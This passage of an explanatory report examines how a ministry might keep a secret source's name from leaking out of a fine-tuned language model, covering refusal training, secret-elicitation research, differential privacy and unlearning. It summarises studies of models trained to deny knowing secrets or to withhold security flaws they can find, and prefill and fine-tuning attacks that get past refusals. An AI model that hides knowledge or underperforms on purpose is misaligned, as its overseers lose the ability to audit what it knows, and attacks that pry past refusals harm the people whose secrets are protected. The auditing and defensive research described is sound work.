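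With nothing deleted, GPT-4o answered 2,370 questions correctly. For 1,380 of these, no single deletion stopped it, in some cases probably because it could answer from its training or from the other nine paragraphs. Where a single deletion could work, GPT-4o suggested a suitable sentence to delete only 54% of the time, which the researchers rated no better than choosing at random. Deletions chosen because they stopped Llama 3 prevented only 41.9% of the GPT-4o answers that a single deletion could have prevented. Rollings and Oard warn that their results guarantee nothing about other models, including future ones.

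## Training a model to withhold what it knows

Besides limiting and auditing queries, the ministry could train the model itself to use secrets in its work but refuse to disclose them, as cleared officials do. An officer who knows the source's name can steer a colleague away from a risky meeting without explaining why. If the model could do the same, the ministry would keep the advantage of training on the whole archive, which it loses if it removes reports or blacks out names.

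To train refusals, developers write questions that seek the secret, pair each one with a refusal, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The chance that the model then names the source is roughly

P(name | question) = P(starts to answer | question) × P(name | question, has started to answer)

Suppose that both probabilities on the right are 50% before this training, so the model names the source one time in four. If the training cuts the chance of starting to answer to 0.01%, the name comes out once in 20,000 attempts. But the other probability may not have changed. An attacker who gets the model past its refusal would then still have a 50% chance of seeing the name. (These figures are invented.)

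### Suppression and absence

A secret is suppressed if the model's weights still hold it but training has made the model unlikely to disclose it. It is absent if the weights hold no trace of it, so the model behaves as if it had never trained on the secret. Unlearning is meant to make a secret absent, while refusal training can at best suppress it. A short conversation with the model may not show the ministry whether a secret is absent or only suppressed.

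Chinese developers have suppressed real knowledge in their models by training them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such topics. The models often refused or answered falsely, but they occasionally answered correctly, so they had retained the knowledge. They became more truthful when the researchers prompted them outside their usual chat format, showed them examples of truthful answers, or fine-tuned them to be honest about unrelated subjects. No method eliminated the false answers.

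The censored models could also judge whether their own answers were false almost as well as an uncensored model could. This would worry the ministry, because a model that refuses to name a source might still react differently to true and false statements about him.

### Models that deny knowing a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a secret but deny knowing it. They then measured how often another model, the auditor, could find the secret:

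| Secret | Model | Examples that taught the secret | Auditor's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 300 conversations with hints about the word | Name the word in one guess |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 500 questions with answers that fit one gender | Choose between two |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 43,000 requests with encoded instructions | Describe the instruction in five guesses |

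The word never appears in its model's training data, and no prompt states the gender, so the models had to infer both by out-of-context reasoning. The researchers added examples of refusals to all three datasets and checked afterwards that the models could still use the secret information.

The auditor was smaller than the model it questioned. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given the model's response to a direct attempt to get the secret, along with the results of one extraction technique. Black-box techniques use only the model's text input and output, though some need more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat window allows. White-box techniques read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and translate them into words or descriptions.

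Black-box techniques did best in all three settings. In the most successful techniques, the auditor wrote the beginning of a reply and the model continued it, which gets past the point where the model would normally refuse. These techniques found the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. White-box techniques also helped with those two secrets, but less. A model can refuse a question without using the secret, and its activations may then show little sign of the secret.

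No technique did well on the secret word. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word, and the success rate rose notably when the researchers also asked for it in another language during the black-box attacks. A source's name is more like the secret word than like a choice between two genders, which is somewhat encouraging for the ministry. But an attacker would have many guesses, not just one as the auditor did.

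White-box tools have improved since then. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. On models of the same kind, their tool found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. However, the tool is often wrong and does not indicate when an answer is uncertain. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), such a tool can also stop detecting a particular concept if it is trained on the activations of secret-keeping models. A ministry that finds nothing with one of these tools therefore cannot conclude that the secret is absent.

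The secrets in these experiments were small and artificial, and the models learned each one in a single round of fine-tuning. The ministry's archive holds thousands of connected facts, so the success rates do not apply to it. The rates also do not show how well a model could resist after more thorough training.

### A more resistant model

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model to be hard to question. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to look for security flaws in code and report only the kinds that a much smaller model could also find.

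They began by fine-tuning it on examples of this behaviour. Next they trained it to resist repeated questioning. Finally, they simulated attempts to undo the behaviour by fine-tuning, and adjusted the weights so that the model would still withhold the flaws afterwards. The table shows how many of the harder flaws the model disclosed after each stage:

| Attempt to get the flaws | Original model | Trained to withhold | Also trained against questioning | Also trained against fine-tuning |
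|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain request | 71.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ten rounds of questioning | 76.5% | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated chat | 32.0% | 28.8% | 22.9% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the smaller model's answers to the same task | 23.5% | 29.4% | 42.5% | 7.8% |

(The original model also does worse after fine-tuning, because it learns to imitate a weaker one.)

This is the best evidence for trained refusals. The finished model disclosed nothing under questioning, although the flaws still appeared in its hidden reasoning about as often as in the original model's. But the ten-round result comes from only 51 conversations, with the smaller model as the questioner, and leaves far too much uncertainty for a secret that has to last 75 years. If 5.7% of such conversations succeeded on average, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that all 51 failed.

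The model's resistance to fine-tuning also eventually failed. The model withheld most of the harder flaws through 384 steps of training on unrelated chat, but after 512 steps it disclosed 40% of them. Training on the smaller model's answers overcame this resistance much sooner. Finke and colleagues say that stronger attacks may succeed, and that they did not try to make the model resist every method.

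### Secrets that shape the answers

A model that uses a secret reveals some of it through its answers, even if it never states it. If the model's answers would be the same whoever the source was, they reveal nothing about him, but then the model is not using his identity. Suppose the ministry's model plans visits for diplomats and always avoids the café opposite the source's office. Someone who asks for 50 itineraries might notice that the café never appears.

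In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven leading models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but when it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In another test, a second model read two stories and tried to pick the one written with a given word in mind. It chose correctly 79% of the time for stories by the leakiest model, compared with 50% by chance.

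The researchers then told the models to avoid anything associated with the word. Exact guesses of the word fell from 45 in 210 trials to 2, but most models now strayed so far from it that the reader usually picked the wrong story. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reader was right only 26% of the time, so someone who knew about the effect could reverse every choice and be right 74% of the time.

These secrets were in the prompt rather than the weights, and a ministry would rarely ask a model for a short story. In five-paragraph essays, which are closer to official prose, only one of the five models tested leaked the word. The ministry's drafts may therefore leak much less than stories would, but anyone checking them would have to look at which subjects the model brings up, as well as search for names.

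### What the weights reveal about fine-tuning

A thief who has the weights does not need to persuade the model to talk. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their base models on the same 10,000 pieces of text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

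average difference = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the base model)

They translated these differences into words. They also magnified a difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, and its answers resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes answered a request for a joke with something like a baking manual.

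The researchers tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An investigating agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. With the differences and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. On specific details, the agent with the differences earned high marks for about 30% of the models, more than 30 times the chat-only agent's rate of about 1%.

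The thief may not need the exact model the ministry started from. In a smaller test, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with an earlier version that had not been trained to chat.

This method is better at finding the subject of a whole archive than a name that occurs in three reports. If most of the ministry's reports were about undersea cables, it could expose the collection programme. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to recovering facts about individuals. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then ran them on a sentence that contained only a person's name. Their tool used the models' activations to answer questions about details such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models were not withholding these facts, and answered correctly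 over 80% of the time when asked directly.

Minder and colleagues also found a way to remove most of the trace. They think the trace comes from overfitting, because every fine-tuning document shares a subject and the model can predict them all better by representing that subject constantly. When they added one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the trace shrank considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. Broad training for general conversation left little or no trace, so training on a ministry's archive may leave less of one if the archive is varied.

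The mixing made the models learn the intended facts less well. This effect was largest in the smallest Llama model, where the trace also disappeared fastest. Even when the mixing works as intended, it hides only the subject of the fine-tuning. The model still contains the facts the ministry trained it to learn, and an attacker can try to extract them in other ways.

### When later training weakens restraint

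The ministry will probably fine-tune its model again as new reports arrive or staff want it to do new things. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmless examples can make a model worse at judging what it should share. They wrote two sets of answers to 3,000 office requests, neither of which contained a breach of privacy. In one set, the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant, while in the other it asked for permission first.

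The researchers fine-tuned six models on each set and tested them on 493 unrelated situations in which a model has to judge whether to share personal information. Training on the freer assistant lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 70.2% relative to their original scores, while training on the cautious one lowered it by less than 1.5%. Among ordinary datasets, conversations about feelings lowered accuracy by 20% to 24% in two models, code that prints its internal variables lowered it by 19% to 20%, and school mathematics had almost no effect.

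Standard tests missed the problem, with the models' scores on a test of harmful behaviour changing by at most 2% after training on emotional or customer-service conversations. Removing the worst tenth of the emotional conversations reduced the damage, cutting one model's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Goel and colleagues studied information in the prompt or in a stored memory, not secrets in the weights, but their results still give the ministry a reason to retest its model's refusals after every round of training, including rounds that involve nothing secret.

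Further training can also bring back suppressed text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, using only novels by Haruki Murakami. They then gave the models summaries of passages by other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced at most 26 consecutive words of the test books. Afterwards, the longest reproduced passage from any of the models exceeded 460 words. The fine-tuning data didn't include these books, so the models must have memorized the passages earlier.

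The researchers could measure each stage of training in Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. The base model's outputs covered up to 92% of a test book. Training it to follow instructions lowered the figure to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that these percentages, and a headline figure of 85–90% for the commercial models, are not valid measurements. They count any run of five words that appears anywhere in the book, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage, and the summaries may have supplied many of the words. Liu and colleagues estimate that chance accounts for about 11% coverage, but they scored books against text generated for unrelated books, so their estimate does not account for words supplied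 by the summary. In Liu and colleagues' tests on other authors' books, 76.6% of the words counted were in runs of only five to nine words.

The percentages are unreliable, but Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text, so both sides agree that suppressed text can return. But these books, like Harry Potter, were widely copied, so a name from three reports may not come back as easily.

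### What refusals can do for the ministry

Refusals are most useful with honest users. Suppose that one ordinary question in 10,000 would lead the model to reveal the source's name, and that refusal training reduces this to one in 10 million. If the staff ask 2,000 questions a day, the model would reveal the name about once every 14 years instead of once every five days. That is a large improvement for little effort, but it still means three or four disclosures in 50 years.

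These invented rates are for users who are not looking for the name. A determined attacker would choose the questions most likely to work, so a low average is a poor guide to what the attacker can get. The ministry can make this harder by preventing users from fine-tuning the model or writing the start of its replies, and by logging what they ask. It can also make refusals depend on each user's clearance. None of these controls applies to a stolen copy of the weights.

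The training also covers only secrets that someone has identified, so it would not protect the workplace unless someone had noticed that the reports reveal it. As with query audits, a refusal can itself reveal a secret. If the model refuses to discuss only the watched site, the refusal could reveal that it is watched, so the ministry would have to train the model to give the same answer about every site.

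## Differential privacy and what it does not cover

Differential privacy limits how much of the source's name reaches the weights, whereas refusal training leaves the name there and tries to keep it out of the answers. It mathematically bounds how much any one record can change the probabilities of what training produces. Because the bound applies to the weights, it holds against a thief who copies them and against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Of the defences discussed so far, only leaving the secret out of the training data also protects against both.

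### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006, after the proof that too many accurate answers let an attacker rebuild a database. It relies on chance. If training includes random choices, the same data can produce many different models, each with some probability. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

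Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that training on D produces a model in S. For example, S could be the set of models that give the source's name when asked. The inequality then limits how much the ministry can raise the probability of getting such a model by adding one particular report to the data.

The number ε (epsilon), called the privacy budget, sets that limit. One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and 2,981 at ε = 8. If ε and δ were both zero, no record would have any influence, and the model would learn nothing from the data, because changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other.

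The number δ (delta) is an allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a value researchers often use, it would have about a 5% chance of publishing at least one of the ministry's 5,000 reports. The definition alone permits this kind of failure, although the usual training method does not fail in this way.

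### Private training, step by step

That method is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of reports, giving each report the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each report in the batch. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that describes the adjustment that would make the report more probable.
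3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's overall length is more than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size to get an average.
5. It adjusts the weights by that noisy average.
6. It keeps a running account of how much of the budget the steps have used, and stops when the total reaches the agreed ε.

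If gᵢ is the gradient for report i, ‖gᵢ‖ its length and B the batch size, the noisy average is

(1/B) × (Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

where each number in the noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. A larger σ means more noise and a smaller ε.

After clipping, even a report with an unfamiliar name cannot change the total by more than C, and the noise is large enough to make a change that size hard to detect.

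Clipping gives no privacy guarantee without the noise. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested the two separately on four small models, with email addresses and phone numbers added to the fine-tuning data. Clipping alone made extraction harder in some of the models, but in Gemma 3 it raised the extraction rate for secrets repeated 50 times from 61.7% to 83.3%.

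### The ceiling on membership tests

The definition limits every membership test, including the likelihood-ratio attack. Let S be the set of models for which a test answers "yes, this report was in the training data". The probability of a yes is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the report was in the data and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not, so the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

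The same reasoning applied to the "no" answers gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. When δ is negligible, a yes can therefore multiply the odds that the report was in the data by at most e^ε. The table shows what this allows:

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Highest probability of membership, starting from 50% | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% | 0.11% |
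| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 99.3% | 12.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 74.9% |

One attack detected 98.1% of a fine-tuned Llama 2's training passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the model had been fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 2, the attack could have detected at most 0.74% of them at the same false-positive rate. At ε = 8, the guarantee would not rule out the original result.

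For extraction, the limit also depends on how easily the attacker could have guessed the secret without the model. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that with δ = 0, if an attacker's list of guesses would have contained the secret with probability κ without the model, access to the model can raise that probability to at most e^ε × κ. Suppose the ministry wants at most a 1% chance that the source is among an attacker's 50 guesses. The guarantee ensures this only if the attacker starts with at least e^ε × 50/0.01 equally likely candidates, which is about 37,000 at ε = 2 and 15 million at ε = 8. If a security service already suspects a workplace with 1,000 employees, its 50 guesses have a 5% chance of including the source, and at ε = 2 the guarantee allows the model to raise this to 37%.

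So a differentially private model may still produce protected text that was easy to guess. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) therefore treats resistance to extraction as a separate property, for which a low ε is neither sufficient nor necessary. This argument matters most for famous copyrighted books. A source's name is hard to guess at first, but it gets easier as an adversary narrows its list of candidates.

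### Records and facts

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, but a secret may appear in several. If ten reports name the source, the ministry has to remove all ten to get a dataset without the name. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so together they can change it by up to e^(10ε). A guarantee of ε = 1 for each report becomes ε = 10 for the group, a factor of about 22,000. That could raise a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 to about 96%.

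The δ grows even faster, because each step multiplies the δ left over from the steps before it. For ten reports at ε = 1, the total is

δ × (1 + e + e² + … + e⁹) ≈ 12,800 × δ

so a δ of 10⁻⁵ for one report becomes about 13% for ten. Che and colleagues show that the true worst case for repeated records is a little better than the simple calculation of ε. With δ = 0 and even odds, the best possible accuracy for detecting the group of ten falls from 99.995% to 99.7%, which would hardly reassure the source.

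Differential privacy therefore protects the ministry's four secrets unevenly. It works best for the watched site, which is the subject of a single report. The source's name appears in three reports, so its ε is three times as large, and the clues to his workplace may add more reports to the group. The collection programme shows in several hundred reports. With 300 reports at ε = 1 each, the group's ε is 300, which is no protection. Private training is designed to let a model learn whatever many records have in common, whether that is regional vocabulary or a secret programme.

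The ministry could choose a larger unit of protection by treating all the reports about one source as a single record, but somebody would first have to identify them all. The program would then clip their combined gradient, and one ε would cover both the source's name and his workplace.

### Why nobody can promise more

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter standard, that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can meet this standard if attackers may have other information. In her example, an attacker knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reports that average, the attacker can work out her height, even if she is not in the data. The proof shows that the same problem applies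 to any useful database, because an attacker may have outside information that, combined with what the database reveals, discloses something private about someone.

Dwork's definition of differential privacy guarantees only that including a person's record makes little difference to the result of an analysis. She illustrates this with a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer, leading an insurer to raise the premium of a man it knows smokes. The study has harmed him, but differential privacy does not prevent this harm, because the study would have reached the same conclusion, and he would have paid the higher premium, even if he had not taken part.

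This is a sensible promise to a patient deciding whether to join a study. It is less useful to the ministry, which wants the secret kept regardless of which report gave it away. Suppose the model learns from 400 reports that the ministry watches every port where a certain cable company operates. The owners of another such port can conclude that it is probably watched too, even if the port's own report was never in the training data. The model has then revealed the secret without violating the guarantee.

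### A budget that every retraining spends

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two properties that determine how the guarantee holds up over time. The first, composition, means that privacy losses accumulate when several analyses use the same data. The second, post-processing, means that no computation on the result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. The guarantee therefore covers future attacks on a stolen model, because any such attack is a computation on the result.

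Privacy loss accumulates across models trained on the same data, an effect called composition, so the protection for a permanent secret weakens with each new model. If the ministry trains a new model on the same reports every year at ε = 1, the total ε for an attacker who has collected all the models is up to 50 after 50 years. More careful accounting gives a lower total, which still grows without limit, though only roughly with the square root of the number of models when each ε is small.

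If a secret expires after some number of retrainings, its owner can divide a fixed privacy budget among them. The owner of a permanent secret can't do this because there is no last retraining. The ministry could start with an ε of 1 and halve it at each retraining, which would keep the total below 2, but the seventh model would have an ε of about 0.016 and would learn almost nothing from the reports.

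The ministry could train one differentially private model, have it write artificial reports, and train all later models on those. The later training counts as post-processing, which uses no more of the privacy budget because it never touches the real reports. This is only a partial solution, since the artificial reports could preserve the ministry's style for decades but few of the facts. *DP-SelFT* (Dong, 2026) uses post-processing within a single round of fine-tuning. It generates artificial data privately, then uses those data to choose what to fine-tune, so repeated comparisons use no more of the budget.

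### What private training costs

VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, is the largest model with public weights that was trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team checked about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized some.

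The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A report of 3,000 tokens would take up at least three sequences, so ε for the whole report could reach 6. Google's training mixture also included some documents up to seven times. The guarantee applies to each copy separately, so ε for a text that occurred seven times could be as high as 14.

VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.24. Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.75, and a somewhat larger GPT-2 from 2019 scored 6.00.

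The ministry would find private training harder than Google did, because it has so little data. Training adds the same amount of noise to each batch regardless of its size, so the noise in the average shrinks as the batch grows. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences. If the ministry used batches of 500 reports with the same settings, the noise in each average would be about 1,000 times as large. Training only an adapter helps, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. An adapter with 1 million weights receives about a thirtieth as much total noise as a full model with 1 billion.

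Even with adapters and 75,000 base training examples, Noor and colleagues found large losses at ε = 5. The table shows accuracy on two tasks, sorting news articles into four topics and deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

| Model | News, ordinary training | News, private | Inference, ordinary training | Inference, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
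| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Guessing would score about 33% on the inference task, which has three possible answers. Methods are improving, but Dong still calls the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning substantial.

Differential privacy most impairs the learning of new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that included AI products launched after its original training. They then had it write articles on those products and checked the claims. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims were correct, and after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% were. With differentially private fine-tuning,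 the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. At ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing about the new products, but it still wrote articles about them.

In a second experiment, GPT-2 trained on the capitals of invented places learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. For a fact that appears in only one report, the definition of differential privacy makes this unavoidable at a small ε, because a model that behaves almost the same with or without the report can't make much use of what only that report contains. Differential privacy therefore cannot give the ministry the model it wanted from refusal training, one that has learned the source's name and uses it without revealing it.

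The guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used it. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues) showed that queries to a fine-tuned model could be used to tell which records were in its original training data, even after private fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that most methods of private fine-tuning left in place nearly all the text a model had already memorized. So if the ministry starts from last year's model, which trained on secret reports without protection, private fine-tuning this year will not protect those reports. Private pretraining also does not protect data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it leaked 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50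 times.

### A narrower guarantee at lower cost

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent only extraction, and reports no visible loss of quality. The method divides the fine-tuning data into two parts and trains a separate model on each. To choose a token, the system combines both models' predictions with the base model's.

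In their simplest example, the next token is one of ten digits. The first model has memorized the right digit and gives it a probability of 91%, with 1% for each of the others. The second model was not trained on it and gives every digit 10%. An older method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each digit and rescales the results to add up to 100%, but the memorized digit still gets 53%. Segal and colleagues divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean before taking the lower values, so that one large probability does not distort the rest. The memorized digit then gets 15%, close to the 10% of a pure guess. Their method also keeps each model's own values for only the ten tokens where fine-tuning made the most useful difference, and takes the rest from the base model.

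They prove a limit on the ratio

P(token | protected system) / P(token | similar system that never trained on the target text)

For rare tokens, whose values come from the base model, the ratio is at most 1.053 times a correction factor. Segal and colleagues expect this factor to be small for most prompts, and their measurements support that, but Segal and colleagues do not prove it. The limit applies to one token at a time, so over a ten-token name, 1.053 compounds to about 1.7 before any correction. For tokens that keep their fine-tuned values, the limit is weaker.

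The proof assumes that at least one of the two models never trained on the secret or on anything equivalent in meaning. It covers an attacker who can query the combined system and see its token probabilities, but not one who has the weights. Treating the ratio as a limit on extraction also assumes that a likelihood ratio is the best evidence an attacker can get, which is true only under further assumptions.

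The method protected arbitrary secrets well in tests. Segal and colleagues trained models on invented names with ten-digit identity numbers, making 50 passes over the data to encourage memorization. An unprotected model revealed the whole number for 73% of the names, while the protected system did so for fewer than 0.1%. Ordinary prose was harder to protect. An attacker given the beginning of a mathematical abstract from the training data predicted the next token correctly 46% of the time, compared with 84% without protection and 38% for abstracts the model had never seen. Segal and colleagues did not test DP-SGD on the same data, so their experiments do not show how much more efficient their method is for equal protection.

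To use this method, the ministry would have to put all three reports that name the source into the same part of the data, along with every clue to his workplace. One overlooked report in the other part would break the method's assumption. A thief who stole the system would have the two models separately and could query the one that had memorized the name.

### How much a large ε is worth

Many private models have an ε of about 8, at which the ceilings in the table rule out almost nothing. Defenders of such values point out that the bound assumes an attacker far more powerful than most, who may know every other record in the data and see every update during training. Real attacks are far less successful than the bound allows. At ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of their secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those with 50 copies in the training data, for which the simple group bound would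 be ε = 250. They also found little difference between ε = 3, 5 and 8.

This is good evidence that even training with weak differential privacy stops the extraction of repeated text. It is weaker evidence about secrets that appear only once, because those were rarely extracted after ordinary training either. In a separate test on Gemma 2 without privacy protection, none of 50 secrets were extracted when each appeared once in the training data, compared with 36% when each appeared five times. The attacker also saw only generated text and took at most ten random samples for each secret. A security service with token probabilities and a list of suspects could learn more.

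Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 because their strongest membership attack had an average AUC of 0.73 to 0.78 at ε = 8, but these figures are a poor measure of how much a model leaks at that setting. The same attack averaged 0.61 to 0.64 at ε = 0.1, where a correct guarantee with a negligible δ allows at most 0.525. Either the attack detected differences between the two groups of texts that were unrelated to training, or the private training did not work as intended.

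Failed attacks can also make a model seem safer than it is. Che and colleagues built a model that repeated a planted text word for word in response to one special prompt, although the standard audits had found nothing. This required deliberate tampering by someone who controlled the training, but it shows how much a test depends on the tester knowing what to look for.

A large ε is thus worth having as a practical defence against known attacks, and the ministry should judge it by test results, as it would judge refusal training. Against attacks that appear in 2046, the ministry can rely only on the bound, which is useful only if the total ε stays small across every report that contains the secret and every model trained on those reports. Suppose three reports name the source and the ministry retrains every year for 50 years. If the privacy losses are simply added up, keeping the total at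 ε = 2 allows each report about 0.013 per training. Ramesh and colleagues' models failed to learn new facts even with budgets hundreds of times larger.

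## Unlearning a secret after training

Differential privacy only helps if it is in place before training starts. Suppose an officer notices, a year after the ministry fine-tunes its model, that three of the 5,000 reports name a source. Deleting those reports from the archive would not change the model. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Researchers have worked on it since about 2015, partly hoping that companies could honour Europe's right to erasure without throwing away whole models.

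### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let M be the training procedure, D the whole archive, F the reports to forget and U the unlearning procedure. As with differential privacy, the definition compares the probabilities of possible models. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(M(D), D, F) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D without F) ∈ S]

The result then has the same distribution as a model that never trained on the three reports. Approximate unlearning aims only for a model that behaves much like one that never trained on them. Researchers have proved limits on the remaining difference for some simpler kinds of model, but Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that most of this work does not carry over to language models because of their size. Developers of approximate methods therefore have to rely on tests.

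Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider a fact removed if the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the fact been different. Suppose the source had one of 1,000 equally likely names. After a true removal, someone who studied the weights for years would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of picking the right name. A model that has merely stopped writing the name may well fail this standard.

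### Retraining all or part of the model

The surest way to unlearn something exactly is to train a new model without it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is often prohibitively expensive for a large base model. The ministry's secret entered during fine-tuning, so the ministry can go back to the base model and fine-tune it on the other 4,997 reports, at about the cost of the original fine-tuning. But if it has built each year's model on the previous year's, it has to return to the last version that predates the three reports and repeat every round of fine-tuning since.

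Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain less in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The trainer divides the data into parts, called shards, and puts each record in exactly one.
2. The trainer trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing.
3. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the trainer saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
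4. To answer a question, the system combines the outputs of all the models.

To delete a record, the trainer takes the one model trained on it, goes back to the copy saved before that record's slice, and retrains from there. With ten shards of 500 reports, deleting one report means repeating at most a tenth of the training. Deleting three reports placed at random would affect 10 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 2.7 shards on average. The 300 or so reports that reveal the collection programme would almost certainly affect all ten, so the method would avoid little retraining. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this problem with deletions spread across many shards among SISA's limitations.

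SISA also has drawbacks before anyone deletes anything. Each model learns from only a tenth of the reports, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the combined models as an ensemble of weak learners. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) says that complex tasks need help from other techniques, such as starting from a model trained on other data. The ministry already starts from a base model, but no single model could connect files in different shards, and making such connections was a main reason for training on the archive. With ten slices per shard, the ministry would also have 100 saved sets of weights to guard. It would have to choose SISA before training, because the method cannot remove anything from a model trained in the ordinary way.

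### Training a model to forget

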